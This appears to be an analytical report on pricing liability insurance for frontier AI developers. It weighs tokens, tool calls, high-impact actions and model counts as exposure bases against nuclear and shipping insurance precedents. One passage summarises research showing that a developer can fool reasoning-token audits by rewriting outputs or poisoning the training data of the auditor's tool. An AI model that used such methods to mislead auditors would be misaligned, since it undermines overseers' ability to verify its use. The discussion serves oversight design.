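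Trout and colleagues removed four duplicates from a university database of AI lawsuits with 415 entries. A keyword search for frontier or generative AI left 217 lawsuits, 173 of them filed between 2023 and 2025. They also excluded OpenAI's one-off removal of shared ChatGPT links in 2024, which would have made up more than 80% of the company's own moderation actions that year.

By 2025 the usage index had risen to 19.26 times its 2023 value and the incident index to 3.77 times, so incidents per unit of usage had fallen to about 20% of their 2023 level. Suppose an insurer had set a rate in 2023 that brought in $1 million in premium for $1 million of expected losses, and never changed it.

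| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Premium at the 2023 rate | $1 million | $19.26 million |
| Expected losses if the average cost per incident stays the same | $1 million | $3.77 million |
| Expected losses if the average cost rises 5.1-fold | $1 million | $19.26 million |

The fixed rate would overcharge about fivefold by 2025, unless the average incident had become about five times as expensive. A few large claims could raise the average that much. If the $1 million in 2023 came from 100 incidents costing $10,000 each, there would be 377 incidents in 2025. At $10,000 each they would cost $3.77 million, but one additional incident with a $15.5 million judgment would use up the rest of the premium. Trout and colleagues think the worst incidents are getting more serious, but their study has no data on costs.

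To see how much the result depended on any one source, they recalculated it without each series in turn. The ratio of incidents to usage in 2025 ranged from 11.2% of its 2023 level, without ChatGPT's users, to 30.9%, without the AI Incident Database, so a fixed rate would overcharge by a factor of between three and nine. They also left out two series at a time, and the ratio fell in 44 of the 45 combinations. The exception left out both the incident database and the lawsuits, so its incident index relied on the two companies' incomplete disclosures and rose to 145.8.

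Missing data may affect the other results more than these tests suggest. In a simple average of four series, removing one can raise the average by at most a third, from 3.77 to 5.03. But the incident index without the AI Incident Database is 5.94. Removing ChatGPT's users also raises the usage index to 33.58, although a simple weighted average could not exceed 23.1. Both figures are probably due to how series with no 2023 value were treated. That treatment makes the fivefold estimate less precise than it looks, although the direction of change is still plausible.

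A more serious limitation is that the incident index does not measure insured losses. It combines actual harm with misuse that the companies stopped and allegations that courts have not decided. The number of lawsuits depends partly on how many lawyers see an opportunity. Media reports rise with public interest in AI, then may fall as failures become too common to be news. Businesses also have good reason not to publicize their own failures. A company that gets better at detecting abuse also reports more of it. With only three annual observations, Trout and colleagues describe their conclusion as directional and make no claim about the absolute level of risk.

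The usage index also measures more than tokens. According to Pichai, Google's monthly volume across its products rose from 9.7 trillion tokens in 2024 to more than 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026, a 330-fold increase. If incidents had grown only a few-fold over the same period, an insurer charging a fixed rate per token would have overcharged by far more than a factor of five.

An insurer can handle a falling rate of incidents by cutting its price each year. But to judge whether tokens are a good exposure base, it needs to know whether a developer with twice the tokens has about twice the losses in the same year. The combined indices don't show this. In the study's only comparison within one company, OpenAI's moderation series rose 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025 while ChatGPT messages rose 5.8-fold. If moderation were a good measure of losses, a fixed charge per message would have overcharged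 by only about 14%. But some of the rise in moderation may be due to OpenAI's spending on detection.

### Why tokens are unequal

Unlike a mile driven, a token is not a fixed unit, because the number of tokens in a text depends on the tokenizer. Anthropic changed its tokenizer with Claude Opus 4.7, and the new one may use up to 35% more tokens for the same text. In *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, Simon Willison tested it on one long set of instructions and found that the count rose 46%, from 5,039 tokens to 7,335. A premium based on tokens would rise with the token count, even if everyone used the model exactly as before.

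Language makes an even larger difference. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026) cites research by Petrov and colleagues in which token costs varied 2- to 15-fold between languages. *Inherited Weights* (2026) describes how to measure this by running the same 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, in 31 languages, through seven tokenizers and comparing each count with the English one. One Brazilian tokenizer replaced up to half of the text in non-Latin scripts with a marker for unknown material, which made its count misleadingly low. An insurer could name one reference tokenizer in the policy and use samples of text in each language to convert every developer's count to it.

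Reasoning creates a different problem, because a model may use many more tokens to reach a slightly better answer. Suppose a developer makes its agent check every payment before sending it, which doubles the tokens per payment and halves the number of errors. The developer's expected losses fall by half, but its premium doubles because the insurer charges for the tokens spent on checking as if the agent were making more payments. Agents are also taking more steps, so customers are using more tokens per task, according to an analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*.

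Other tokens have little to do with anyone's decision to use AI. Google generates AI summaries above its search results, and Pichai says that more than 2.5 billion people see them each month. In May 2026, customers who accessed Google's models directly accounted for about 820 trillion tokens a month, roughly a quarter of the company's total. Search summaries can give dangerous advice, but they cannot withdraw money from someone's bank account. A flat rate per token could therefore make Google look several times riskier than a developer that serves only business agents, when the reverse might be true.

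The number of people affected matters too. Sunil (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s top user consumes 100 billion tokens a month*, describes a single customer that uses as many tokens each month as 100,000 people using a million each. If that customer runs one repetitive job, a fault might produce one large commercial claim. Among 100,000 individuals, a few may be in a mental health crisis, so the developer's main risk might be a wrongful-death suit.

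Companies sometimes increase their token use for reasons unrelated to how much work they need done. ITPro reports that Uber encouraged employees to use as many tokens as they could, a practice known as tokenmaxxing, then introduced spending caps after using up its annual AI budget in four months. A token-based premium would have risen when Uber encouraged token use and fallen when it capped spending, even though much of the extra use may have been harmless.

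### Tasks, tool calls and high-impact actions

A single agent action can cause a larger loss than a million words of chat. A million words is about 1.3 million tokens, while an agent might use 5,000 tokens to pay an invoice, so a token base would assign the chat about 260 times as many exposure units as the payment. But if the agent sends $200,000 to the wrong account, the loss will probably exceed any loss the chat ever causes.

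Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers also monitor how agents use tools. This monitoring could supply other exposure units, such as tool calls and high-impact actions. A tool call is a request from the model to another program, such as a calendar or a payment system. High-impact actions are tool calls that change something important outside the conversation, such as those that make financial transactions, write to external systems or run code.

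| Unit | Advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Matches the error rates that testers measure | A task may take seconds or weeks, and a log may not show where one ends |
| Tool call | Agent software can record it automatically | Reading a calendar counts the same as deleting a database |
| High-impact action | Closest to the losses an agent can cause directly | Misses harm from words alone, and the insurer has to define "high-impact" |

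Charging per task would make the premium depend on how the customer describes the work, even if the chance of each payment going wrong stayed the same. A customer could describe "close this month's accounts" as one task or as 300 separate payments. Longer tasks also give the agent more opportunities to fail.

Tool calls are easier to count, but an agent can combine many actions into one call. For example, it can pay 300 suppliers with 300 calls or with one call that uploads a payment file. The number of payments, or their total value, would be a better measure of the possible loss. Value works best for misdirected money, but it would be a poor guide to the harm from a wrong dose of medicine, since a fatal dose may cost only pennies.

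A count of high-impact actions is a suitable exposure base for only some of the claims against a frontier developer. People have sued developers over conversations in which the model did nothing but reply, which this base would count as zero exposure. A developer with both a public chatbot and business agents would need at least two units, for example tokens for the chatbot and high-impact actions for the agents.

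Logs can already be used to distinguish many of these actions. Trout and colleagues describe monitoring systems that record whether each tool call reads, computes, writes or dispatches something, and whether a person approved it. An insurer could count only writes and dispatches, and use approval as a rating variable. That count would miss an agent that reads confidential records and repeats them in its answer, so data leaks would need a separate charge.

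### Classing tokens by use

An insurer can keep tokens as the base and set a different rate for each use, much as workers' compensation insurers set different rates for carpenters and clerks. In a hypothetical example, a developer processes 1,000 trillion tokens a year.

| Use | Tokens per year | Pure premium per billion tokens | Expected losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search summaries | 600 trillion | $10 | $6 million |
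| Public chatbot | 200 trillion | $100 | $20 million |
| Coding | 150 trillion | $60 | $9 million |
| Agents that move money or change outside systems | 50 trillion | $500 | $25 million |
| Total | 1,000 trillion | $60 on average | $60 million |

Suppose 100 trillion tokens shift from search summaries to agents during the year. The total number of tokens stays the same, so a flat rate of $60 per billion still brings in $60 million in premium. Expected losses rise to $109 million, because each of those tokens is now 50 times as risky. With a separate rate for each class of use, the premium would rise with expected losses.

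At first, an insurer would have to set these rates using judgement and tests of how often models fail in each use, then revise them as claims arrive. A few broad classes would be enough at the start, because dividing a small number of claims among fifty classes would leave most classes with no claims.

Developers would also have a reason to assign tokens to the cheaper classes, as Californian builders apparently did with wages. At the rates in the example, moving 10 trillion tokens from agents to coding would save a developer $4.4 million. A coding agent that can also run its code on a company's live systems could plausibly belong to either class.

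The insurer can reduce this problem by defining classes by what a model can do instead of what the customer says it is for. An insurer can check in the system's settings whether an agent has permission to send payments, but classifying a conversation as medical advice or general conversation takes judgement, and another AI model would probably have to make that judgement millions of times a day. The insurer could use permissions for most of the classification and judge content only for the riskiest parts of the chatbot's use.

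### Auditing the count

Token counts look easy to verify because they determine customers' bills. OpenAI gives business customers usage records that can separate input, output, cached and reasoning tokens. An auditor could compare the developer's reported token counts with these records and with the revenue from those tokens.

The developer's conflicting incentives also discourage underreporting, since it wants to report more tokens to customers and fewer to the insurer. If the average price is 99 cents per million tokens and the pure premium is 5 cents, a developer that leaves a million tokens out of both records loses 99 cents in revenue to save about 5 cents in premium.

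This check works only for tokens that appear on a bill. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) explains that many of Anthropic's customers pay by the token, while individuals can pay a fixed monthly fee. Free and internal use produce no customer bill. For tokens that no bill records, the insurer would depend on the developer's own logs, perhaps with a rough check against the chip time needed to process them. Even this rough check is difficult at Anthropic, which runs its compute as a single pool for all purposes and, as Tom's Hardware reports, does not disclose how it divides the total.

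*Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a way to catch developers that overcharge customers by overstating token counts. An outside auditor with access to the model estimates how many tokens it should use for a given piece of text and compares this with the number the developer reports. About 70 queries were enough to catch a dishonest developer reliably. An insurer could use the method to check that the developer counts the tokens in each text correctly, but it would not reveal conversations left out of the total.

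Hidden reasoning is harder to audit. *Token Inflation* (2026) shows that a developer can mislead one of the methods for estimating how much reasoning an answer required, either by rewriting its answers or by supplying poisoned training data for the auditor's tool. Disclosing more data does not solve the problem if the developer controls all of it. The paper concludes that independent verification requires trusted execution, meaning protected hardware that ties the reported count to the program that ran. These attacks raise the count, whereas an insured developer would want to lower it, but control over the evidence could presumably help it hide tokens too.

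A developer can also legally reduce its token count by adopting a more efficient tokenizer or training its models to reason in fewer words. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* cites research that cut the number of tokens by 15% to 30% in poorly served languages by reallocating the tokenizer's vocabulary. These changes lower computing costs, so developers have a reason to make them regardless of their premiums. The insurer needs a clause that lets it adjust the rate when they do.

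Privacy limits how closely an insurer can examine token use. A monthly total reveals almost nothing about individual users, and tool permissions reveal only a little, but sorting conversations by subject requires a person or program to read them. Trout and colleagues propose that developers share only anonymous, aggregated categories, such as a shift from customer support to financial advice. That protects users but prevents the insurer from checking the classification. An independent auditor could inspect a small random sample under confidentiality rules and give the insurer only an error rate.

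Customers may object to the storage of more data, even if the insurer never sees it. Mowshowitz mentions data-retention issues with Anthropic's Fable model when explaining the company's difficult third quarter. A developer might reasonably prefer a higher premium to a logging requirement that drives away customers. For most purposes, the insurer could let the developer delete the conversations and keep only the counts, but it may need the original exchange to investigate a claim.

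### Models that other people run

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. The developer receives no requests from these copies, so its token count for them is zero, but it could still be liable for harm they cause. Someone harmed by the model could sue the developer for releasing it without adequate testing or safeguards, and a disclaimer in the licence may not bind a victim who never agreed to it. It is still unclear how often such a claim would succeed.

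Suppose a developer processes 100 trillion tokens in one year, with expected losses of $100 per billion tokens, and then publishes the model's weights. The next year, its customers move 80 trillion tokens of use to cheaper hosts, and new users elsewhere add 300 trillion. The developer's expected liability for each token processed by someone else is a quarter of its expected liability for each token it processes itself.

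| | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens the developer processes | 100 trillion | 20 trillion |
| Tokens others process | 0 | 380 trillion |
| Premium on the developer's own tokens, before expenses | $10 million | $2 million |
| Developer's expected losses | $10 million | $11.5 million |

The premium falls by 80% while expected losses rise by 15%. The gap could be much larger, because people who run their own copies can remove safeguards that the developer would enforce on its servers. The gap would be smaller if courts usually held only whoever runs the copy responsible.

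The insurer of a business that runs its own copy of a model has a simpler task, because the business can count tokens on its own machines. Public data can easily miss this use. For example, the measure of business spending in the study by Trout and colleagues covers payments for access to developers' models but leaves out models that companies run in-house.

For the developer's insurer, every substitute for a token count has a serious flaw. Cloud companies could report how many tokens they process with the model, but not how many are processed on private servers. Some websites publish download counts, but a single download may serve millions of people or never be used, and users can share copies. An insurer could extrapolate from the large hosts, though the people most likely to misuse a model have good reason to avoid them.

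The insurer could charge a single premium when the developer releases a model, which would avoid counting the tokens that copies process. But the developer cannot recall the copies, so the insurer would have to predict decades of use. Alternatively, the insurer could exclude released models and price only the use it can measure, which would leave the developer to pay any claims over the copies itself. It could also charge an annual premium for each released model, which would continue even when the developer processes none of that model's tokens.

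## The number of models as an exposure base

An insurer could charge a developer a fixed amount a year for each model in service, much as car insurers charge by the vehicle. This requires no data on usage, so it would work even for a model that other people run on their own machines. Similarly, US nuclear operators already share the cost of very large accidents according to how many reactors each has, and shipowners do so according to the total size of their ships.

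### Price-Anderson and the charge per reactor

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 created two layers of insurance for nuclear accidents that harm the public. In the first, each plant buys $500 million of private cover. Insurers price this cover by site because all the reactors on a site share one limit. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average 2025 premium at about $1.1 million for a single-reactor site and $1.5 million across all sites.

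If an accident causes more than $500 million of damage, the owners of all the large reactors in the country pay the rest, in equal shares per reactor. Federal rules cap each share at $158.026 million per accident and $24.714 million a year, according to eCFR's *Provisions Applicable Only to Applicants and Licensees Other Than Federal Agencies*. The pool has 95 reactors, so this second layer provides about $15 billion. Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) says a 5% surcharge can raise the cap to $165.9 million per reactor and the total cover from both layers to about $16.3 billion.

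Suppose an accident causes $5 billion of damage. The plant's own insurance pays $500 million, which leaves $4.5 billion, or $47.4 million per reactor. A company with 20 reactors would owe $947 million over two years, even if the accident happened at someone else's plant. Owners have never had to make such a payment. The accident with the most claims, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost insurers about $71 million.

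Equal shares ignore differences in size and safety between reactors. This would be a serious flaw in an ordinary premium, which has to reflect expected losses. But the owners pay only after an accident, when they know the bill, so the number of reactors only has to divide it in a way they will accept.

Small reactors make the count harder. Reactors of 100 to 300 megawatts each at the same site count as one if their combined capacity is no more than 1,300 megawatts. In the Congressional Research Service's example, a plant with six 120-megawatt reactors would owe at most $165.9 million after an accident, instead of $995.6 million.

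Reactors below 100 megawatts are outside the second layer. NuScale has designed a plant with up to six 77-megawatt reactors. With all six, it would have almost two-thirds of the capacity of the plant in the example, but its owner would pay nothing towards an accident elsewhere. The required insurance for these smaller reactors is $185 for each kilowatt of heat output, multiplied by a factor between 1 and 2 that depends on the nearby population, with a minimum of $4.5 million and a maximum of $74 million.

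### Shipowners' mutuals and tonnage

Most shipowners insure their liability through protection and indemnity clubs, mutual insurers that they own. The twelve largest clubs cover about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage, according to American Club's *International Group of P&I Associations*. Clubs measure a ship by its gross tonnage, which depends on the ship's internal volume.

The first P&I clubs charged every member about the same rate per ton. This was roughly fair because the members were local shipowners with similar ships on similar routes, but i-law's *P. &. I Clubs Law and Practice* explains that careful owners subsidised the owners of badly maintained ships. Clubs refined the rate over time, and UK P&I Club's *Fair and sustainable pricing* describes a system that now rates each member individually.

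Tonnage matters more for large claims than for small ones. The table combines the American Club's account with Standard Club's 2020 *Underwriting methodology*.

| Part of a claim | Who pays |
|---|---|
| Up to $3 million | The member, through its own premiums over several years |
| $3–10 million | All members of the club, by a formula that includes tonnage and premium |
| $10–50 million | All twelve clubs, by tonnage, premium and claims record |
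| $50–100 million | 7.5% by the club with the claim, and the rest by all clubs according to tonnage |
| Above $100 million | Mostly outside reinsurers, which the clubs pay at a fixed rate per ton for each type of ship |

A member's record is useful for predicting small claims because it contains many of them. It is much less useful for predicting the largest claims, which Standard Club describes as mostly random and not necessarily related to a ship's size or how well its owner runs it. Like the number of reactors, tonnage is therefore partly a convenient way to divide the cost.

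The rate for the top layer still depends on the type of ship. At the rates in Gard's *Reinsurance arrangements for the 2026 policy year* (2025), the top layer for a ship of 100,000 gross tons costs about $43,000 a year if it is a clean tanker (one that carries lighter, refined products), $102,000 if it is a container ship and $315,000 if it carries passengers. The container rate rose 15% for 2026 because of recent losses, according to UK P&I Club (2025), while most other rates fell. *P&I reinsurance rates expected to increase further heading into 27/28 renewals* (Jimenez-Sanchez, 2026) reports that container ships are again under scrutiny because of the *Dali*, which destroyed a bridge in Baltimore in 2024.

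Shipowners' Club's *Premiums that provide certainty in uncertain times* explains that most clubs collect part of the premium in advance and the rest over the next few years, when they know more about the claims. Clubs may also make an unplanned charge after a bad year.

### Why reactors and ships are easy to count

A reactor owner cannot hide a reactor or secretly turn one into two, because each needs a federal licence, takes years to build and stays in one place. Ships move, but governments register them and certify their tonnage, so the club that insures them doesn't have to rely on the owner's figure.

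Most US reactors are also within about a factor of three of each other in capacity, so counting each reactor once is not very unfair. Ships vary much more in size, which is why clubs use tonnage. An owner pays the same reinsurance charge for one ship of 100,000 tons as for two ships of the same type at 50,000 tons each, and so can't lower the charge by spreading the same tonnage over more or fewer ships.

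Models are hard to count because a developer can copy one in minutes, change it every week and sell it under several names. The EU requires developers to notify the Commission of their largest models, which creates a partial register, but the register doesn't settle what counts as a separate model.

### What counts as one model

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cybersecurity and infrastructure organisations. The two have the same underlying model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. When a Fable 5 user asks about certain risky subjects, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic says this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. An insurer would therefore count three products but only two underlying models.

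In the EU, whether a changed model counts as a new one depends on who changes it. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its main pre-training run, the initial stage in which it learns from a large body of data. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that anything the original developer does to the model after that, including fine-tuning it for a special purpose, is part of the same model. Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

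This rule makes clear which company has the legal duties, but an insurer that adopted it would miss some large changes in risk. *European commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes institutions that quickly and materially changed a model's capabilities by fine-tuning it with far less compute than the one-third threshold. Developers can do the same to their own models, as OpenAI did when it used reinforcement learning to teach o1 to reason.

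An insurer could still count models by pre-training run, with exceptions. One unit would be one base model in use for a year. A base model here means the model produced by one pre-training run, plus everything the developer later makes from its weights. A model in use for six months would count as half a unit, just as a car insured for six months counts as half a vehicle-year.

| Case | How to count it |
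|---|---|
| New version of the same base model | No new unit, unless independent tests show a large gain in dangerous capabilities |
| Copy fine-tuned by the developer for one customer or industry | Same as a new version |
| Smaller model distilled from a larger one | A new unit, because it has different weights and needs its own tests |
| System that combines several models | No unit for the system, and one for each base model in it, however many products use that model |
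| Same model with fewer safeguards | No new unit, but a higher rate |
| Retired model | Part of the count until nobody can use it |
| Unreleased model | Part of the count once the developer uses it for anything beyond testing |
| Copy modified by another company | A matter for that company's insurer, while the original stays in the developer's count |

The exception for dangerous capabilities is the hardest to apply, because the insurer and the developer would have to agree before the policy begins on which tests to use and how large a gain in capability counts. The rule also needs a minimum model size, because developers train many small models as experiments. But a minimum could let a developer deploy a dozen small models without adding to its premium, just as NuScale's six reactors avoid the second layer of nuclear insurance.

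The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a better solution for the annual fees it charges plants. For small reactors, it adds up the heat output of every reactor on the site and bases the fee on the total, regardless of the number of plants or licences. An insurer could likewise add up the training compute of all of a developer's small models and treat them as one unit once the total passed a set level.

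### The rule applied to Anthropic

As of the end of November 2026, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists 25 current and recently retired models. Sixteen are active, seven are retired, and two are "deprecated", meaning they still work but Anthropic plans to withdraw them.

Claude Opus 3 is not among the 25. Anthropic retired it in January 2026 but has kept it available to paying subscribers and to developers who request access, so it is still in use and brings the number of names in use to 19. The table shows how much the count depends on the counting rule. It assumes that the later Fable and Mythos models also come in pairs that share one underlying model.

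| What the insurer counts | Number | Annual premium at $1 million each |
|---|---|---|
| Every name on the list | 25 | $25 million |
| Names in use, including Opus 3 | 19 | $19 million |
| Names in use, with each Fable–Mythos pair counted once | 16 | $16 million |
| Base models in use, if each new first digit means a new pre-training run | 9 | $9 million |
| Product lines on sale (Fable, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku) | 4 | $4 million |

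The figure of nine is the closest to the proposed rule, but it relies on a guess that Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 share one base model and Opus 5 and 5.5 share another. Anthropic's public documents don't confirm this. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* gives a training-data cutoff of January 2026, while its *Models overview* gives June 2026 for the current model, Fable 5.2. The newer model evidently learned from newer data, but that could come from either a new pre-training run or more training on top of the old one.

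The insurer would have to ask for Anthropic's training records and compare them with its cloud bills. The rule therefore works only if the developer cooperates, and applying it takes much more effort than counting reactors.

Customers may still be using a model through Amazon's Bedrock service or one of Google's cloud services after Anthropic has withdrawn it, because those services set their own retirement schedules. Anthropic's retirement date is therefore not enough to remove a model from the count. If a developer has published a model's weights, people can keep using it indefinitely, so it would never leave the count.

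An insurer could still charge a lower rate for a retired or idle model. Standard Club refunded up to 75% of the premium, excluding certain reinsurance costs, for a ship that spent at least 30 days in a safe port with no cargo and only a safety or security crew. After 90 days, the owner also had to give a week's notice before the ship sailed again, so that the club could inspect it. The equivalent of a safe port for a model is storage that no user can reach. Anthropic keeps the weights of its retired models and hopes to make the models publicly available again, so the insurer would want notice before that happened.

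### Whether losses rise with the number of models

Suppose one developer has a single model with 500 million users, and another has ten models with a million users each. If each user adds 10 cents a year to expected losses, the first developer's expected losses are $50 million and the second's are $1 million. To collect the combined $51 million through an equal charge for each of the 11 models, an insurer has to charge $4.6 million per model.

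| | One popular model | Ten little-used models |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 500 million | 10 million |
| Expected losses | $50 million | $1 million |
| Premium at $4.6 million per model | $4.6 million | $46.4 million |

The first developer pays less than a tenth of its expected losses, and the second pays 46 times as much as it should. Adding a model also distorts the premium. If half the first developer's users switched to a second, equally safe model, the developer's premium would double, but its expected routine losses would stay the same.

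A model with few users can also be dangerous. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly*, Anthropic gave a preview of Mythos to about 150 organisations in April 2026, and by June they had found more than 10,000 critical security flaws in their own systems. An attacker with the same access could have looked for such flaws in other people's systems. Counting models would at least include the preview, whereas counting tokens might put its exposure close to zero. But a charge per model would be the same for the preview as for Claude Haiku 4.5, a much less capable model.

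Models from the same developer are also likely to share flaws, because they share training data and methods. Suppose each of two models has a 2% chance a year of helping to cause a disaster. If the causes are unrelated, the chance that at least one model does is almost 4%. If the only cause is a shared flaw that an attacker could exploit through either model, the chance may remain close to 2%. The second model then adds almost nothing to the chance of a disaster, but a charge per model still doubles the premium. The disaster could be larger, though, since the flaw would affect the users of both models.

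An insurer could correct for some of these differences by giving each model a weight, as clubs do with ships. But weighting models by the tokens they process gives the developer's total tokens, and weighting them by training compute gives its total training compute. The number of models no longer affects the total, just as the number of ships doesn't matter when a club charges by the ton. A weighted count therefore has the same strengths and faults as the measure used for the weights.

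*When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) proposes AI insurance pools modelled on shipowners' clubs. Each member's contributions would depend on the scale of its AI use and on its safety practices. Companies above a set level of activity, such as 10,000 employment decisions a year, would have to join. The proposal doesn't use the number of models to set either contributions or the threshold for joining.

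For a business that uses someone else's model, the number of models has the same fault as training compute, because a clinic and a bank using the same model would pay the same premium. A business that adds a second model to check the first would also have its premium doubled for taking a precaution.

### Incentives to merge, rename and withhold

If compulsory insurance or much higher policy limits made a charge per model large enough to matter, a developer could reduce the charge in several ways without making its models safer.

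The easiest way for a developer to lower its model count is to change what it calls a model. If the insurer counts products, the developer can put four models behind one product and have software choose which one answers each request. If the insurer counts only major versions, the developer can call its next model 5.9 instead of 6. Counting base models prevents both, if the insurer can see the training records. But a developer could then keep training the same base model for years to avoid starting a new unit, so the rule needs an exception that starts a new unit when dangerous capabilities increase greatly.

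A developer could also actually merge its models, replacing several specialised ones with a single general one. A small model that only sorts emails can do little harm, but a charge per model would encourage the developer to use its most capable model for that job too. More of its customers would then depend on the same model and be exposed to the same flaws.

Retiring old models sooner would also reduce the count. This may improve safety if newer models have better safeguards. But Anthropic acknowledges on its deprecation page that when a model is retired, customers have to move to new versions, researchers lose access to a model they are studying, and some new safety risks arise. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and a large enough charge would give developers a reason to give less notice.

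The most worrying response to a per-model premium would be for a developer to withhold a model from the public and use it only inside the company. If the insurer counted only released models, the developer could use its most capable system for research without paying a premium for it. Outsiders would also have less chance to discover the model's faults. Counting models from their first serious internal use would remove the saving, but the insurer would have to know that the model exists. Cloud bills and chip records would show a large training run, but not how the developer used the resulting model.

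Counting every new version as another model could discourage repairs. If each version added $1 million to the premium, a developer might delay fixing a dangerous fault, or bundle the fix with its next major release. The insurer should therefore never charge for an update whose only purpose is to make a model safer.

### A fixed charge for each evaluation

Some of an insurer's costs depend on the number of models. Before it covers a new model, the insurer needs to test what the model can do, try to get past its safeguards and read the developer's safety reports. This review takes about the same effort whether the model will have a thousand users or a hundred million. Its cost is a fixed expense per unit in the premium equation, so the number of models is a sensible base for that part of the premium, even though it is a poor one for expected losses.

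The Nuclear Regulatory Commission charges for oversight per reactor. Its annual fee for the 2026 fiscal year is $5.879 million for each operating power reactor and $325,000 for each closed one with spent fuel still on site, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Updates License Fees*. The fees pay for work such as safety regulation and research, not for accidents, so it matters much less that they don't vary with each reactor's risk.

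Anthropic's release schedule offers a rough guide to what evaluating each release might cost a developer. The dates on its deprecation page, together with the Mythos preview in April, imply 13 releases between February and November 2026, counting each Fable–Mythos pair once. Judging by their version numbers, five look like new base models and eight like updates. If a full evaluation of a new base model costs $2 million and a shorter test of an update costs $250,000, evaluating all 13 would cost $12 million.

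| | Number | Cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New base models | 5 | $2 million | $10 million |
| Updates | 8 | $250,000 | $2 million |
| Total | 13 | | $12 million |

Anthropic spends more than that on compute in a typical three hours, so the charge would be unlikely to affect what it releases. An update that proved much more capable than expected would need a full evaluation. A version with fewer safeguards, such as Mythos 5, would need its own test of the remaining safeguards, but the insurer could reuse most of the results from Fable 5.

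The insurer should collect the fee before the developer first uses a model for real work, inside or outside the company. If the insurer waited until public release, a developer could avoid both the fee and the examination by using the model only internally. When an update only fixes a fault, the insurer could pay for the examination and recover the cost through the rest of the premium.

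## Catastrophic and shared-cause losses that volume does not track

A premium based on usage suits losses that come from many unrelated mistakes. But a frontier developer can also face claims from one flaw that affects many customers at once, or from a single theft or attack that does enormous damage. If people use its models N times a year, the expected loss and its variability depend on N differently in each case.

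### How losses change with use

If mistakes are unrelated and each use has a chance p of causing a loss of L, then

expected loss = N × p × L

standard deviation ≈ L × √(N × p)

The standard deviation measures how far a typical year's losses are from the average. As a fraction of the expected loss, it is 1 ÷ √(N × p), where N is the number of tasks and p is the chance that a task causes a loss. This fraction halves when use quadruples. Suppose customers give the models one billion tasks a year, and each task has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $1,000 loss. The developer can expect 1,000 losses totaling $1 million, with a standard deviation of about $32,000, or 3% of the expected loss. With 100 billion tasks, the expected loss is $100 million and the standard deviation is 0.3% of it.

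Now suppose all the risk comes from one shared flaw. The flaw appears each year with probability q, and if it does, it causes a loss of L in a fixed share s of all uses.

expected loss = q × s × N × L

standard deviation = s × N × L × √(q × (1 − q))

The ratio of the standard deviation to the expected loss no longer depends on N, so more use does not make losses steadier. Suppose the same billion tasks carry a 1% yearly chance of a flaw that hits one task in 10,000. The flaw would cause 100,000 losses of $1,000 at once, or $100 million. The expected loss is $1 million, as before, but the standard deviation is about $10 million. With 100 billion tasks, both figures are a hundred times larger, so the standard deviation is still about ten times the expected loss.

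Some disasters need only one event, such as the theft of a model or one successful misuse. If the yearly chance of the event is r and the damage is D, the expected loss is r × D, which does not include N. Use can still affect r a little. Suppose 20 groups want to use a model for a serious attack, and each has a 0.1% chance a year of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 2%, and it stays there if the model's ordinary customers grow from 10 million to 100 million while the number of such groups remains 20. Opening a restricted model to the public might raise the chance a lot, because all 20 groups could then gain access.

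| Source of loss | Expected loss if use doubles | Relative swing if use doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated mistakes | Doubles | Falls by about 30% |
| One flaw in a fixed share of uses | Doubles | Stays the same |
| A single theft or attack | Barely changes | Barely changes |

### What a proportional rate gets wrong

A developer that faces all of these losses has an expected loss of roughly

expected loss = F + v × N

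where F is the fixed amount from single events and v is the expected loss per use from everything else. A rate that is purely proportional to use has no F, so the insurer has to recover that money by raising the charge per use.

Suppose two developers each have a 1% annual chance of a theft that causes $5 billion of damage, so F is $50 million for each. Their other expected losses are $100,000 per trillion tokens.

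| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per year | 900 trillion | 100 trillion |
| Expected losses from use | $90 million | $10 million |
| Expected losses from theft | $50 million | $50 million |
| Total expected losses | $140 million | $60 million |
| Premium at $200,000 per trillion tokens | $180 million | $20 million |

The rate collects the right total, but the large developer pays $40 million too much and the small one pays a third of what it should. As the market grows, the rate also collects too much in total. If both developers doubled their use, expected losses would rise from $200 million to $300 million, while premiums would rise to $400 million.

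Basing the premium on volume also creates poor incentives. Either developer could cut its premium by turning customers away, but this would not change the chance of theft. Better security would make theft less likely, but it would lower the premium only if the insurer also had a rating variable for security.

A policy limit also changes how the insurer's expected payment varies with tokens. Suppose each developer has a limit of $50 million a year, and its losses from use are mostly unrelated mistakes. The large developer's routine claims would use up its limit almost every year, so the insurer would pay $50 million whether or not a theft happened. For the small developer, the insurer would expect to pay $10 million in routine claims plus a 1% chance of the remaining $40 million, or $10.4 million. The large developer has nine times the small developer's tokens, 2.3 times its expected losses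 and 4.8 times its expected insurance payment. Past about 500 trillion tokens, extra use adds almost nothing to what the insurer pays.

The limit has a similar effect on the $100 million shared flaw. With a $50 million limit, the insurer's expected payment is 1% of $50 million, or $500,000. If use doubled, the flaw would cause $200 million of damage, but the expected payment would still be $500,000.

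### Dependence on a few providers

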